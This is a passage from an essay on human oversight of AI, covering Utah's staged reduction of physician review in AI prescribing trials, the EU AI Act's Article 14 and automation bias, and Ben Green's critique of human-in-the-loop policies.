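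Utah's programme is a formal version of such a trial. State law lets the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a field relax a rule for one company for a limited time. The office explains that many rules predate the technology, so they can block useful products for reasons unrelated to the harm they were meant to prevent. The office wants evidence on whether the relaxed rule should change.

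### Reducing oversight on purpose

In October 2026, Utah began a trial that lets Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that the second-stage reviews are daily. The state's general description of its prescribing trials gives different intervals.

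| Stage | Press accounts of the Nolla trial | The state's general description |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves each prescription | Two physicians independently approve each prescription |
| Second | Daily review after the prescription | Weekly review after the prescription |
| Third | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly audit of at least 10% |

Human checking falls sharply over these stages, as it did at Minot, but here officials decided on the reduction beforehand, published it and attached conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets a company apply for lighter review only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops", which are cases it must refuse to handle itself. A severe adverse event or critical failure brings back full physician review. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial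 Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts twelve months, and all parties must sign any change to the safety protocol. By contrast, the alert forces in Europe loosened custody without having to go back to Congress.

However, physicians who approved everything unread would meet the 95% condition, because they would agree with the AI 100% of the time. A review that had already become a formality would therefore help the company qualify for less review. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations. That figure is much more informative if the clinicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Having two physicians judge independently should help, but both may lean towards the same recommendation. Planting a few prescriptions with obvious mistakes would show whether the physicians were reading them.

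The requirement of no missed hard stops also depends on how many patients need one. If 5% do, only about 15 of 300 cases test the requirement, and passing all 15 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%. The state also has outside auditors stress-test the guardrails, and they could supply many more such cases.

Sampling in the last stage will find common problems but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the company issues 500 prescriptions a month and one of them is harmful. A random 10% sample would include the harmful one in only about one month in ten, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. This may be acceptable for mild acne, since the treatments are low-risk creams and gels and patients can report side effects. The office says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

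Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, even when no physician reads it before it reaches the pharmacy. The name makes somebody answerable if a patient is harmed, but a pharmacist would be wrong to take it as a sign that a doctor has considered the case. The handlers at Minot made a similar mistake when they assumed that other handlers had done their checks.

Physicians who raised concerns about the earlier refill trial had limited influence. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every refill, which it said ensured that the programme was "already operating safely". It also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public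 meeting.

The office has since tightened that trial. Previously, Doctronic could seek to move to the second stage after filling 250 prescriptions in total, most of which could have been for one or two common drugs. Now it must fill 250 for each group of medications. The state also removed two drugs from the approved list, and describes its exchange with the board as "a feature of the arrangement". It hasn't said whether the board's criticism led to these changes. Officials in the nuclear cases rarely added protection until after a public disaster, but here they acted without one.

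The refill trial is still weak evidence that staged reduction works. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the company was only in the first stage, so this shows little about how the system performs when physicians stop approving each refill. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

### What can a law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those for diagnosing patients or selecting job applicants (European Commission, *Article 14*). According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article makes the organisation using the system assign this work to competent, trained staff with enough authority, so merely having a person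 present does not satisfy the law.

Article 14 also requires a company that supplies a system to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Lawmakers recognised how a human check becomes a formality, but awareness is a weak protection because it doesn't give reviewers the time or evidence to judge the output for themselves. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of their errors, so it doesn't show that they would have done better without the AI.

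The AI Act makes suppliers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, though they control only some of its causes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital or employer decides how many cases each reviewer gets and what happens to those who disagree with the machine. The article on users' duties partly fills this gap by requiring "competent" staff with "authority", but those staff can still have too little time.

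For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the act also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for police, border control, migration and asylum where other law considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exceptions may remove the second check where people most need it. The second check would also add less than it seems to if both people see the same poor photograph and confidence score.

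*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the awareness duty into questions for companies that use AI in hiring, such as whether the system offers several alternatives rather than a single prediction, and whether more than one person oversees each case. These questions make a vague duty easier to inspect, but a company could answer most of them from its design documents without finding out whether its reviewers catch errors. A question about how many planted errors the reviewers caught in the past year would be harder to answer without testing them.

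Most of this is not yet in force. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, if anything determines whether a human can really take over, it will be contracts between companies. The delay gives suppliers time to test their oversight arrangements, but also less reason to hurry.

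Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is also quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, both in a White House policy framework and in state legislation.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks requirements for human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies expect. Second, the policies still make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because a human is supposedly checking them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause. Green also says overseers often have many cases to review on tight schedules (Ford School, *Green describes practical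 problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Utah's reply to its medical board comes close to what Green describes, since officials treated a physician's review as enough to make the refill programme safe. They could also cite other safeguards, including monthly reports and limits on which drugs the AI could renew. But they assumed the review was strong, and the agreement rate they were collecting could not test that assumption.

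Green would move the main burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review. The agency could then no longer use an untested check to justify a risky system. The process would be slow and expensive, and a small agency may lack the staff to run a proper test. An agency with a poor manual process might keep it for years while waiting for approval of something better.

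Institutional review can become a formality too, as the announced inspections at Minot largely had. Evidence gathered before an algorithm goes into use will go out of date as reviewers get used to the algorithm. If reviewers catch 58 of 60 planted errors in the first month, somebody needs to plant another 60 a year later, when the reviewers have come to expect the algorithm to be right.
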